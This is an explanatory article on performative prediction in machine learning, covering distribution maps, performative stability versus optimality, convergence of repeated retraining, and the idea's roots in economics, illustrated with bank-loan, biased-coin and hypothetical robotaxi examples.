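# Performative prediction: a theory of data that reacts to the deployed model, and whether it describes robotaxis

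## What does it mean for a model to change the data it later sees?

Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory about predictive models whose use changes the data they later receive. A prediction is called performative when making it or acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. The theory dates from 2020, but economists have debated the same problem in their own forecasts since the 1920s.

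Suppose that a company records ordinary traffic among human drivers and uses the recordings to build the software that drives its robotaxis. The software is cautious, keeping a long distance from the car in front and braking whenever somebody moves into that space. Over some months, other drivers notice that these cars always give way, and they start to pull in ahead of them where they would not have risked it with a human driver. When the company records traffic again for the next version of the software, the new recordings contain more abrupt lane changes than the old ones, partly because of the software itself. Whether real drivers behave like this would have to be measured; the example assumes only that they could.

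*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020, founded the field. It describes a bank that judges a loan applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which further raises the risk of default. Even if the bank interpreted its old records correctly, its estimate is wrong for the new loan, because those records do not include the effect of acting on the estimate.

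### Loss, risk and the fixed distribution

A model here is a rule that uses known facts about a case (its features) to predict an outcome. For the bank, the features might be income and payment history, and the outcome is whether the customer defaults. The rule's adjustable numbers, such as the weight it puts on income, are called its parameters. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the whole list of parameters, so choosing θ means choosing the model.

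To compare models, we need to measure how bad a wrong prediction is. This measure is the loss, written ℓ(z; θ), where z is a single case with its features and outcome. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use snowfall as an example. If five inches fall, a forecast of six seems better than a forecast of ten. A common choice of loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Suppose a bank counts a default as 1 and a repayment as 0, and predicts a default probability of 0.1. The loss is 0.81 if the customer defaults and 0.01 if the customer repays. A model's risk is its average loss over all the cases it might be applied to. Training means searching for the θ with the lowest average loss on a collection of past cases.

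An average over "all the cases a model might meet" presupposes a distribution, D, which gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome. Ordinary learning theory takes D as fixed, so new cases keep arriving in the same proportions whichever model is in use. If old and new cases come from the same D, the average loss on a large sample of old cases is a good estimate of future loss, and a developer can compare a thousand models on one sample without putting any of them into use. The Carnegie Mellon notes state the assumption explicitly, saying that for the time being, our actions do not change the distribution. This is a safe assumption for snow, since no forecast affects the weather that afternoon, but it may be false for loans and traffic.

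### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a function, D(θ), which they call the distribution map. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that appears once the model with parameters θ is in use. A different lending model, for example, leads to a different population of loans and defaults. For robotaxis, θ describes the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, and D(θ) is the traffic that forms around cars running it.

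The map does not specify how or why the data change. People might respond out of self-interest, out of habit or without knowing that a model exists. The response can also affect different parts of the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank's interest rate changes the outcomes, while customers who know about the model may change their features, for example by altering their payment patterns. The paper suggests that the bank could perhaps handle the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each rate it might charge. Altered payment patterns are harder to handle because they break the correlations that the model learned from historical data.

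With the map in place, the natural measure of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. This is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

E stands for the average and Z for a case drawn at random. The formula gives the average loss over the cases that result after the model is put into use and the world responds. The parameters θ occur twice in it because changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are scored. The standard methods for minimizing risk do not carry over because they rely on a fixed distribution, where changing θ changes only the predictions. In practice, the bank also generally does not know the map, and it has data only from the models it has used.

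Suppose the bank assigns a single default probability p to a group of similar applicants, so that p is the model's only parameter. At the ordinary interest rate, 10% of them default. The bank adds a surcharge in proportion to p, which raises the default rate to 0.10 + 0.5p. Training on the old loans gives p = 0.10, which matches their default rate and has an average squared loss of 0.09. Once the model is in use, the default rate is 15% and the average loss is 0.13. The 0.13 is the model's performative risk, which the bank could not have estimated from the old loans alone, however many it had.

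### Changes that would have happened anyway

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. A recession raises defaults whatever the bank predicts, and roadworks change how people drive whether or not a robotaxi is near. Researchers call any change in the data's distribution "distribution shift", whatever its cause, and a performative shift is the part that deploying the model causes. They use "concept drift" for the general problem of learning while the distribution changes over time.

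The performative part of a shift is the part caused by the choice of model, so finding it means asking what the data would have looked like in the same month if the bank had used a different model. If we write the distribution as D_t(θ), with t for the date, the performative effect is the difference between two models at the same date. If the data differ between two dates under the same model, the difference has some other source. The basic theory drops the t. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, say that deployment is the only cause of shift in the map. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the same model must therefore produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed.

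"Performative Prediction" severely restricts the problem by treating the model as the only cause of change in the data. Work on concept drift allows for any source of change, and according to the paper, that generality has made it hard to agree on a common language and objective. Making the model the sole cause gives a well-defined quantity to minimize. The drawback is clear with robotaxis, because a driver who has spent a year learning that the cars give way will probably treat them differently than in the first week, even if the software hasn't changed.

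The distinction matters to a developer because retraining on fresh data, the usual response to rising errors, has different effects in the two cases. If a recession caused the errors, the retrained model will not affect the economy, but if the old model caused them, the new model will change the data again. A rise in defaults after launch cannot show which happened, since both would produce it. Running different models at the same time on comparable groups of customers gives better evidence of the cause.

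### Self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions

A performative prediction can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted outcome more likely, or self-negating, making it less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a video platform as an example of the first. If its model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it and watch. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating. When a navigation service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

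The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling in the sense that a higher estimate produces more defaults, but the estimate can still be wrong. In the calculation above, the bank predicted a default rate of 10% and got 15%. The imagined robotaxi shows the opposite tendency. If its software predicts that few drivers will pull into the space ahead, the car will leave that space open, and drivers who notice will use it.

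Kehrenberg and colleagues rightly argue that Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, doesn't cover all of these cases. It fits the loan customer who adjusts payment patterns to look safer, but not the drivers who crowd onto the recommended road, because they are following advice rather than manipulating anything.

### The idea before machine learning

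In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible, because a forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. The classic case is a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they fear the bank will fail, and their withdrawals make it fail.

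Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied formally to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asking whether a public forecast could influence behavior and still turn out correct. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the leader or the underdog. All three used a fixed-point theorem from topology to prove that a correct public forecast can exist in principle.

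Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a graph to show that a forecast of a single number can be correct even when publishing it changes the outcome. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 1. The graph is a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, and forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. The curve R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. In the hypothetical bank, that point is p = 0.20, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

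This proof depends on continuity. If a candidate's supporters all turn out when the forecast share is below one half and all stay at home otherwise, no published forecast can be right. Even where a correct forecast exists, Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster of 1954 may never find it, because doing so requires knowing the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

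*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removes part of the difficulty for predictions that affect outcomes but leave features alone. It proves, without assuming continuity, that a forecaster who may randomize can always use observed data to find predictions that are correct on average, to any desired accuracy. But it also constructs a case in which the predictions match the outcomes even after taking features into account, yet explain none of the variation in them. The bank example is less severe, but its correct forecast of 0.20 still has a performative risk of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.13 of the incorrect forecast.

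The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* traces it to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who explained it in a 1956 BBC radio talk. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is taking part in a marriage rather than reporting on one. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied the term to economics, where a model can likewise affect the market it describes.

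The best-known example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argue from the history of the Chicago options exchange that markets changed in ways that made the model's assumptions more accurate, and that traders used the theory to profit from prices that departed from it. In their account, the model did not succeed by discovering existing price patterns. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, cautions that prices moving closer to a model after its adoption are consistent with performativity but do not prove it, since they might have moved for other reasons. He also argues that not just any formula could have become true through use. If an algebra mistake had doubled the theoretical prices, people trading on them would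 have lost money systematically and the formula would not have lasted. He also allows for counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world fit it less well.

Little of this reached statistics or machine learning before 2020, when "Performative Prediction", by Perdomo and colleagues, adapted the old question to machine-learning models and changed it in the process. A macroeconomic forecast is one public number about the whole economy, whereas a lending model issues a separate prediction for each applicant, and the shift in the data is the sum of many individual reactions. The economists of 1954 were also looking for a forecast that was exactly right. A machine-learning model comes from a limited family of rules, and often no rule in the family can match the outcomes perfectly, so the aim becomes low loss. A model that is the best available for the data it has produced (a stable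 model) need not be the one with the lowest performative risk (an optimal model). The 2020 framework also made it possible to analyze retraining mathematically, until then a task for engineers. A developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model and repeats, and the analysis concerns the conditions under which the sequence of models converges.

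## What counts as a good model when the data reacts to it?

In the hypothetical bank example, the only correct forecast is a default rate of 20%, which has a performative risk of 0.16. If the bank instead predicts that nobody will default, it adds no surcharge and 10% of the applicants default. That forecast is wrong, but its performative risk is only 0.10. For a forecast default rate p, the performative risk is 0.10 + 0.3p, so every forecast below 20% has a lower risk than the correct one.

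On a fixed distribution, the forecast that matches the outcomes also has the lowest squared loss, but this may not hold when the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define two standards for such data, stability and optimality.

### Decoupled risk and the two definitions

Performative risk uses the same θ to produce the data and to predict them. The decoupled performative risk uses a separate model for each role:

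DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ′) ], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model in use and θ′ is the model we score on the resulting data. The performative risk is the case where the two are the same, so PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A developer who has collected enough records under θ can estimate DPR(θ, θ′) for any θ′, because scoring a model on existing records does not require deploying it.

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ_PS produces:

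DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ) for every θ

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ

The definitions differ only on the right-hand side. For stability, we compare all models on the data that the stable model produced, whereas for optimality, we score each model on the data it would produce itself. Retraining doesn't change a stable model, since that model is already the best fit to its data.

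An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. Otherwise, neither property implies the other. An optimal model is not stable if some other model fits the optimal model's data better. A stable model may be the best fit to data that are hard to predict, when a different model would have produced easier data.

A problem can also have an optimal model but no stable one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is one half or more and always 1 if it is lower. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but a forecast of one half has the lowest performative risk, 0.25. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also gives a problem with its optimum at one half and no stable point.

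Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a developer can collect data under the current model, fit the best model to that data and see whether it does better than the current one. If it doesn't, the current model is stable. Checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would perform on data that nobody has seen yet. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stability as a property of a single model.

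### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss has one known feature, X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX, so a larger θ means predictions further from ½. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ measures the link between feature and outcome without any model, and ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the outcome in the same direction. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction.

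Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration. Before any model is deployed, a coin with X = +1 lands heads 70% of the time and a coin with X = −1 lands heads 30% of the time. The best fit to these data is θ = 0.2. Once that model is deployed, coins with X = +1 land heads 74% of the time, so its prediction of 70% is too low.

Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24. Deploying that model raises the frequency of heads to 74.8%, so the next round gives θ = 0.248. Each new θ equals 0.2 plus one fifth of the old one, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often the coins then land heads. This is the stable model, and in general it is θ = μ/(1 − ε).

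To find the optimal model we need the performative risk. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the average squared loss is (q − p)² + q(1 − q). For coins with X = +1, q is 0.7 + 0.2θ and p is 0.5 + θ. Coins with X = −1 are the mirror image and have the same loss. Substituting and simplifying gives

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

This curve is lowest where its slope, −0.4 + 1.2θ, is zero, which is at θ = 0.333. In general the optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε). The same calculation with different models in the two roles gives the decoupled risks:

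| Model in use | Loss of θ = 0.2 | Loss of θ = 0.25 | Loss of θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 (fitted to the original data) | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| θ = 0.25 (stable) | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| θ = 0.333 (optimal) | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

The performative risks are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right: 0.1940, 0.1875 and 0.1833. The stable model (middle row) has the lowest loss on its own data, but the optimal model (bottom row) does not. On the data the optimal model produces, θ = 0.25 would have a loss of 0.1792, compared with the optimal model's 0.1833.

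A developer who had found the optimal model could lose it through routine retraining. The best fit to the data in the bottom row is θ = 0.267, with a loss of 0.1789, which looks like an improvement on the optimal model's 0.1833. But deploying this model makes the coins less predictable, and the loss turns out to be 0.1860. Further retraining leads back to θ = 0.25.

### Why the bolder forecast has the lower loss

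The formula (q − p)² + q(1 − q) shows where the optimal model's advantage comes from. The first term is the error in the forecast. The second is the uncertainty of the outcome, which remains even if the forecast is exactly right and is greatest when heads and tails are equally likely.

The stable model predicts 75% for coins with X = +1, and 75% of them land heads, so its forecast error is zero and its loss of 0.1875 comes entirely from uncertainty. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but only 76.7% land heads. This exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the loss, but it also moves the coins further from fifty-fifty, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.0086. The bank that predicts no defaults benefits in the same way, since an outcome with a 10% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

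Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, call this the error-uncertainty tradeoff. In ordinary machine learning the uncertainty is fixed, so a developer can only reduce the error. With performative data, accepting some error may reduce the uncertainty by more than that. They show that the optimal forecast is more extreme than the truth if outcomes move toward the forecast, and too cautious if outcomes move away from it, as when drivers crowd onto a road because it was forecast to be clear. In the coin example, setting ε to −0.2 gives a stable model of 0.167 and an optimal one of 0.143.

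The optimal forecast is therefore usually wrong, and someone who wants to act on it may reasonably object. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for an expert, human or AI, whose reward depends on a strictly proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the highest expected score to an expert who reports exactly what they believe, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. The paper proves that when the report does affect the outcome, the report with the highest expected score almost never matches what the expert expects to happen once it is out. This result requires mild smoothness conditions and excludes reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

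Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the probabilities in the best-scoring report and the probabilities that resulted from it averaged 0.10. These were toy problems, so we can infer little about real forecasts from the size of the error. They prefer stable forecasts because, in this setting, stable forecasts are the same as honest ones and have no such error.

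More than one forecast can be honest, though. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would come true if published: 10%, 60% and 90%. Their squared losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so by this measure a 90% chance of a bank run is as good as a 10% chance. Performative risk with a squared loss measures only prediction error. If the developer cares which outcome occurs, the loss has to include that preference, and Perdomo notes that the framework allows this.

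### How far apart can the two models be?

In the coin example the stable model is almost as good as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove a theorem that explains when to expect this. Every stable model and every optimal model satisfy

distance between θ_PO and θ_PS ≤ 2Lε/γ

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. In the theorem, this movement is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance you must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. If L is small, even a large shift in the data has little effect on the loss.

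The third quantity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A loss with γ above zero is called strongly convex. Its graph is a bowl that curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ², so the loss always increases as θ moves away from the bottom.

To prove this, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. On the stable model's data, the stable model is at the bottom of the bowl, so the optimal model's loss is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Switching the optimal model to its own data can lower its loss by at most Lεd, because the two sets of data are at most εd apart. By definition, the optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so the largest possible reduction must be at least as big as the smallest possible increase: (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd. Dividing by d gives the theorem.

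For the coin, if we keep θ between 0 and 0.5 so that every prediction is a valid probability, L is 1 and γ is 2. The theorem then allows a distance of up to 0.2, and the actual distance is 0.083.

A developer therefore loses little by settling for a stable model when people barely react to it. Perdomo and colleagues note that adding a quadratic penalty on large parameters increases γ, which extends the result to losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this remedy for forecasts because an honest report would no longer earn an expert the best score, even if the report had no effect. The distance does not depend on how the developer trains the model, and *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes it as an irreducible gap that belongs to the problem.

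### When the stable model is the worst one

The theorem gives only an upper limit, which can be too large to be useful. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all models, even with a strongly convex loss. The gap between the stable model and the optimal model can also be arbitrarily large.

In their example, deploying θ always produces the single data value z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term lowers the loss when θ and z have the same sign, and the second raises it as θ moves away from 0. The constant β determines how strongly the data affect the choice of θ. If the deployed model is θ = 0, then z = 0 and only the second term remains. The best choice is again θ = 0, so this model is stable. It is the only stable model unless ε = γ/β.

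Substituting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the number in brackets is negative and the bowl is upside down, with the stable model at the top. For example, if β and γ are both 1, ε is 0.8, and θ can range from −10 to 10, the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is 0 for the stable model and −30 at either end of the range. (The loss can be negative because only differences matter here.) If θ can go up to 100, the gap grows from 30 to 3,000.

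The example does not contradict the distance theorem. With θ limited to 10, L is also 10, and the theorem implies that the stable and optimal models are at most 16 apart. This bound is true but uninformative, since no permitted model is more than 10 away from zero.

Retraining does not help either. The best fit to the data from any model is 0.8 times that model's θ, so a developer who starts at 10 moves to 8, then 6.4, and eventually approaches 0. The performative risk rises from −30 to −19.2 and then to −12.3. Retraining in this example converges whenever ε is below γ/β, and throughout the upper half of that range it leads to the worst model available. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear their own views repeated and do not learn how those views would fare elsewhere.

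*Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), gets the same result from the coin with its ordinary squared loss, so the result doesn't depend on the contrived-looking loss function in this example. The tutorial sets μ to 0, so the feature has no predictive value until a model uses it. The performative risk is then 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ², and θ = 0 is stable. For ε between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to θ = 0 even though that model has the highest risk.

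The model θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty when X = +1 and tails with certainty when X = −1. If ε = 0.8, it is right 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.10. Because certainty was too strong a prediction, retraining lowers θ to 0.4. The coins react by landing on the predicted side only 82% of the time, and the loss rises to 0.154. Each later retraining fits the model to the latest data, but the loss rises again once the coins react. The process ends with a model that has a loss of 0.25 and predicts 50% for every coin, which matches the coins' true odds but doesn't help anyone guess how a coin will land.

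A forecaster can pass tests of whether predictions match outcomes and still have a high performative risk. In Perdomo's example of correct but uninformative forecasts, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between one half and a number slightly above it is correct on average and has a loss of about 0.25. Forecasting 0 every time, or 1 every time, has a loss of 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster who passes a sufficiently demanding set of such tests is stable, so passing them is no evidence of a low performative risk.

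These cases are all constructed, and they require the data to react strongly to the model. In the coin example with μ = 0, the stable model becomes the worst one only if raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises the frequency of the event by more than five points. A developer cannot tell from a stable model's own data whether the reaction is that strong. Suppose a robotaxi's software correctly predicts that drivers will often pull into the space ahead and brakes early for them, which encourages them to keep doing it. Refitting the software to its latest recordings would change nothing. Fewer drivers might pull in ahead of a slightly firmer driving policy, but the recordings cannot show this because they all come from traffic around the more cautious one.

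## When does repeated retraining settle down?

In the hypothetical bank example, retraining moves the forecast toward the correct one. The bank first predicts a default rate of 10% and sees a rate of 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and gets 17.5%, then predicts 17.5% and gets 18.75%. Each round halves the distance to the stable forecast of 20%. In other problems, such as the one where the forecast alternates between 0 and 1, retraining never settles. The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which exactly one stable model exists and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

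### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

The condition involves three numbers: the sensitivity ε and the strong convexity γ, which also appear in the distance theorem, and the smoothness β. Formally, a distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right side contains the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance. In the bank example, raising the forecast by 0.1 turns 5% of the loans from repayments (0) into defaults (1). That moves 0.05 of the probability a distance of 1, so W₁ is 0.05 and ε is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5.

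The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The slope is taken with respect to θ, and with several parameters it is a list of numbers, the gradient ∇ℓ. Training aims for the θ where the average slope is zero. A loss is β-jointly smooth if its slope changes by at most β when θ moves by one unit, and by at most β when the case z moves by one unit. The second condition limits how much a change in the data can change the average slope.

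The formal condition for γ, the minimum curvature, is that for every case z and every two models,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

With one parameter, this means the slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ. The slope of the bank's squared loss is 2(p − y), where y is the outcome, so β and γ are both 2.

Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data produced by θ, so that one round of retraining replaces θ with G(θ). The theorem says that

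‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is a single stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. The ratio is 0.5 for the bank and 0.2 for the coin with ε = 0.2, and retraining converged at exactly those rates in the two examples. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) points out that changing the units of the parameters leaves the ratio the same, because β and γ change along with ε.

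Retraining can take a long time to settle even when the ratio is below 1. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value takes 7 rounds if the ratio is 0.5 and 44 if it is 0.9. A company that retrained every three months would need less than two years in the first case and eleven years in the second.

### Why the distance shrinks

The proof is short when the model has one parameter. Let θ and θ′ be two deployed models, and let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from them. Suppose neither a nor b is at the edge of the permitted range, so the loss curve that each one minimizes has zero slope at that point.

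1. On the data from θ, the average loss has its bottom at a. Its slope changes by at least γ per unit, so at b the slope has a size of at least γ|a − b|.
2. On the data from θ′, the slope at b is zero. At the point b, then, the slopes for the two sets of data differ by at least γ|a − b|.
3. The two sets of data are at most ε|θ − θ′| apart in earth mover's distance, and moving a case by one unit changes its slope by at most β. The slopes at b therefore differ by at most εβ|θ − θ′|.

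Together, steps 2 and 3 give γ|a − b| ≤ εβ|θ − θ′|, and dividing by γ gives the theorem. The curvature limits how far the shift in the data can move the retrained model. Perdomo and colleagues use gradients to extend the argument to many parameters and to models at the edge of the range.

A contraction is a rule that brings every two points closer by a fixed factor. When retraining is a contraction, there is exactly one model that it leaves unchanged, a result known as the Banach fixed-point theorem. There cannot be two such models, because retraining would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction must shrink that distance. To see why there is at least one, suppose that each round of retraining halves the distance between any two models, and that the first round moves the model by one unit. The next round moves it by at most half a unit, the one after by at most a quarter,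 and all the rounds together by at most two units. The models therefore approach a limit, and retraining leaves that limit unchanged.

The theorem limits the size of the reaction but not its direction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which travelers avoid a route when its forecast travel time is long, which shortens the trip. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each minute in the forecast above 30 takes half a minute off the actual time. A forecast of 40 minutes for a rainy day leads to a trip of 35. If the next forecast is 35, the trip takes 37.5 minutes. Retraining overshoots every time, but the error halves with each round, so the forecasts approach 36 minutes and 40 seconds.

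### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail no matter how weakly the data react to the model. In their example, the loss is βyθ, the model θ can range from −1 to 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. Let β be 1 and ε be 0.001. If the developer deploys θ = 1, the outcome is 0.001 and the loss on these data is 0.001θ, which is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 produces an outcome of −0.001, which makes the loss lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The stable model is θ = 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

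This loss is a straight line, so even a tiny slope puts the best fit at one end of the range. Adding the penalty (γ/2)θ² turns the line into a parabola. The best fit to the data that model θ produces is then −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as that lies within the range. With γ = 0.01, retraining from θ = 1 gives −0.1, then 0.01, and so on toward 0.

The example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is a large constant and y is again εθ. At the kink, a tiny change in the data can change the slope a lot. Starting from θ = 2, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 if ε is 0.1 and −50 if ε is 0.01. When the reaction is too strong, with εβ/γ at 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle even with the squared loss. For example, if deploying θ produces the outcome 1 + θ, each retrained model is one unit higher than the last.

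These examples show that no weaker set of conditions of this kind can guarantee convergence for every problem, though a particular problem may violate the conditions and still converge. This matters because *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* points out that two of the most common losses, squared loss and log loss, usually fail the strong-convexity condition. Many pairs of weights for income and payment history fit a single customer's record equally well, so the loss is flat between them. Lee and Zrnic (2026) note in *Partially Performative Prediction* that the proof needs only the average loss to be strongly convex, on every distribution that can arise. With squared loss, a linear model meets this weaker condition if its features vary enough among customers.

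### Retraining in small steps

Full retraining finds the best fit to each new set of data. A cheaper method, repeated gradient descent, takes one step downhill and then deploys the result:

new θ = θ − η × (average slope of the loss at θ, on the data from θ)

The step size η is a small positive number. In the bank example, the average slope at p is 2(p − 0.10 − 0.5p), which simplifies to p − 0.20. With η = 0.1, each step moves p a tenth of the remaining distance to 20%.

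If the default rate were fixed, the slope would rise by 2 for each unit of p, but the reaction reduces this to 1. For greedy updates in general, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues replace γ with γ − εβ, which they describe as the effective strong convexity of the problem. Once this number reaches zero, the updates may no longer move the model toward a stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence for small steps only for ε below γ/(β + γ), which is half the range for full retraining when β and γ are equal. They asked whether small steps were really worse or their analysis was too crude, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that the analysis was too crude. They prove that gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β, provided the steps are small enough and the stable model is not at the edge of the permitted range. For ε at or above γ/β, they give a problem where no choice of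 step sizes leads to convergence.

### Limited data and costly deployments

The results so far assume that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ) after each deployment. A real developer sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on large enough samples brings the model within any chosen distance δ of the stable one and keeps it close. Their guarantee requires εβ/γ to be below one half and the sample size to grow like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the number of features plus the outcome. With ten features, halving δ multiplies the required sample size by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The samples must be this large because the proof requires each one to resemble the full distribution in earth mover's distance, a much stronger condition than fitting a model requires.

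Mendler-Dünner and colleagues remove the exponential growth by following the model's updates directly. They compare two schedules. Under "greedy deploy", the developer observes one case, takes one gradient step and deploys the new model at once. Under "lazy deploy", the developer takes many steps on data from the same deployed model before releasing the next, and waits longer each time. Both converge if εβ/γ is below 1. With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k deployments, the same rate as in ordinary learning. With lazy deployment, it falls at close to 1/k² if the number of cases collected before the kth deployment grows like k². Cutting the squared distance by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 10 times as many lazy deployments, or 100 times as many greedy ones. However, the same reduction requires roughly 1,000 times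 as many cases with lazy deployment, compared with 100 times as many with greedy deployment.

They also ran simulations in which the model had to estimate the average of data that shifted with its estimate. Greedy deployment did better when the reaction was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. This fits the theory, because the reaction reduces the progress made by each greedy step, whereas a lazy developer fits the model to data that don't shift during the fitting. In practice, developers often can't choose between the two. A robotaxi company cannot release new driving software after every lane change it records, so something like the lazy schedule is its only option.

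Sampling error also carries over between rounds, because an error in one model changes the data used to train the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show that confidence regions that ignore this inherited error can miss the stable model far too often, even after many rounds. As a simple example, suppose the reaction is linear and self-fulfilling, and each round adds sampling error of the same size. After many rounds, an interval that should contain the stable value 95% of the time contains it about 91% of the time if the ratio is 0.5, and about 61% if the ratio is 0.9. Gao and colleagues correct the intervals by deploying slightly altered models to estimate how strongly the data respond.

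### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Swapping two of a network's internal units gives different parameters but identical predictions, so the loss can have several equally low points with higher loss between them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by working with predictions, since the squared loss is convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the parameters. The paper also assumes that the data react to the predictions, which is more realistic because a loan applicant responds to a score and never sees the network's weights.

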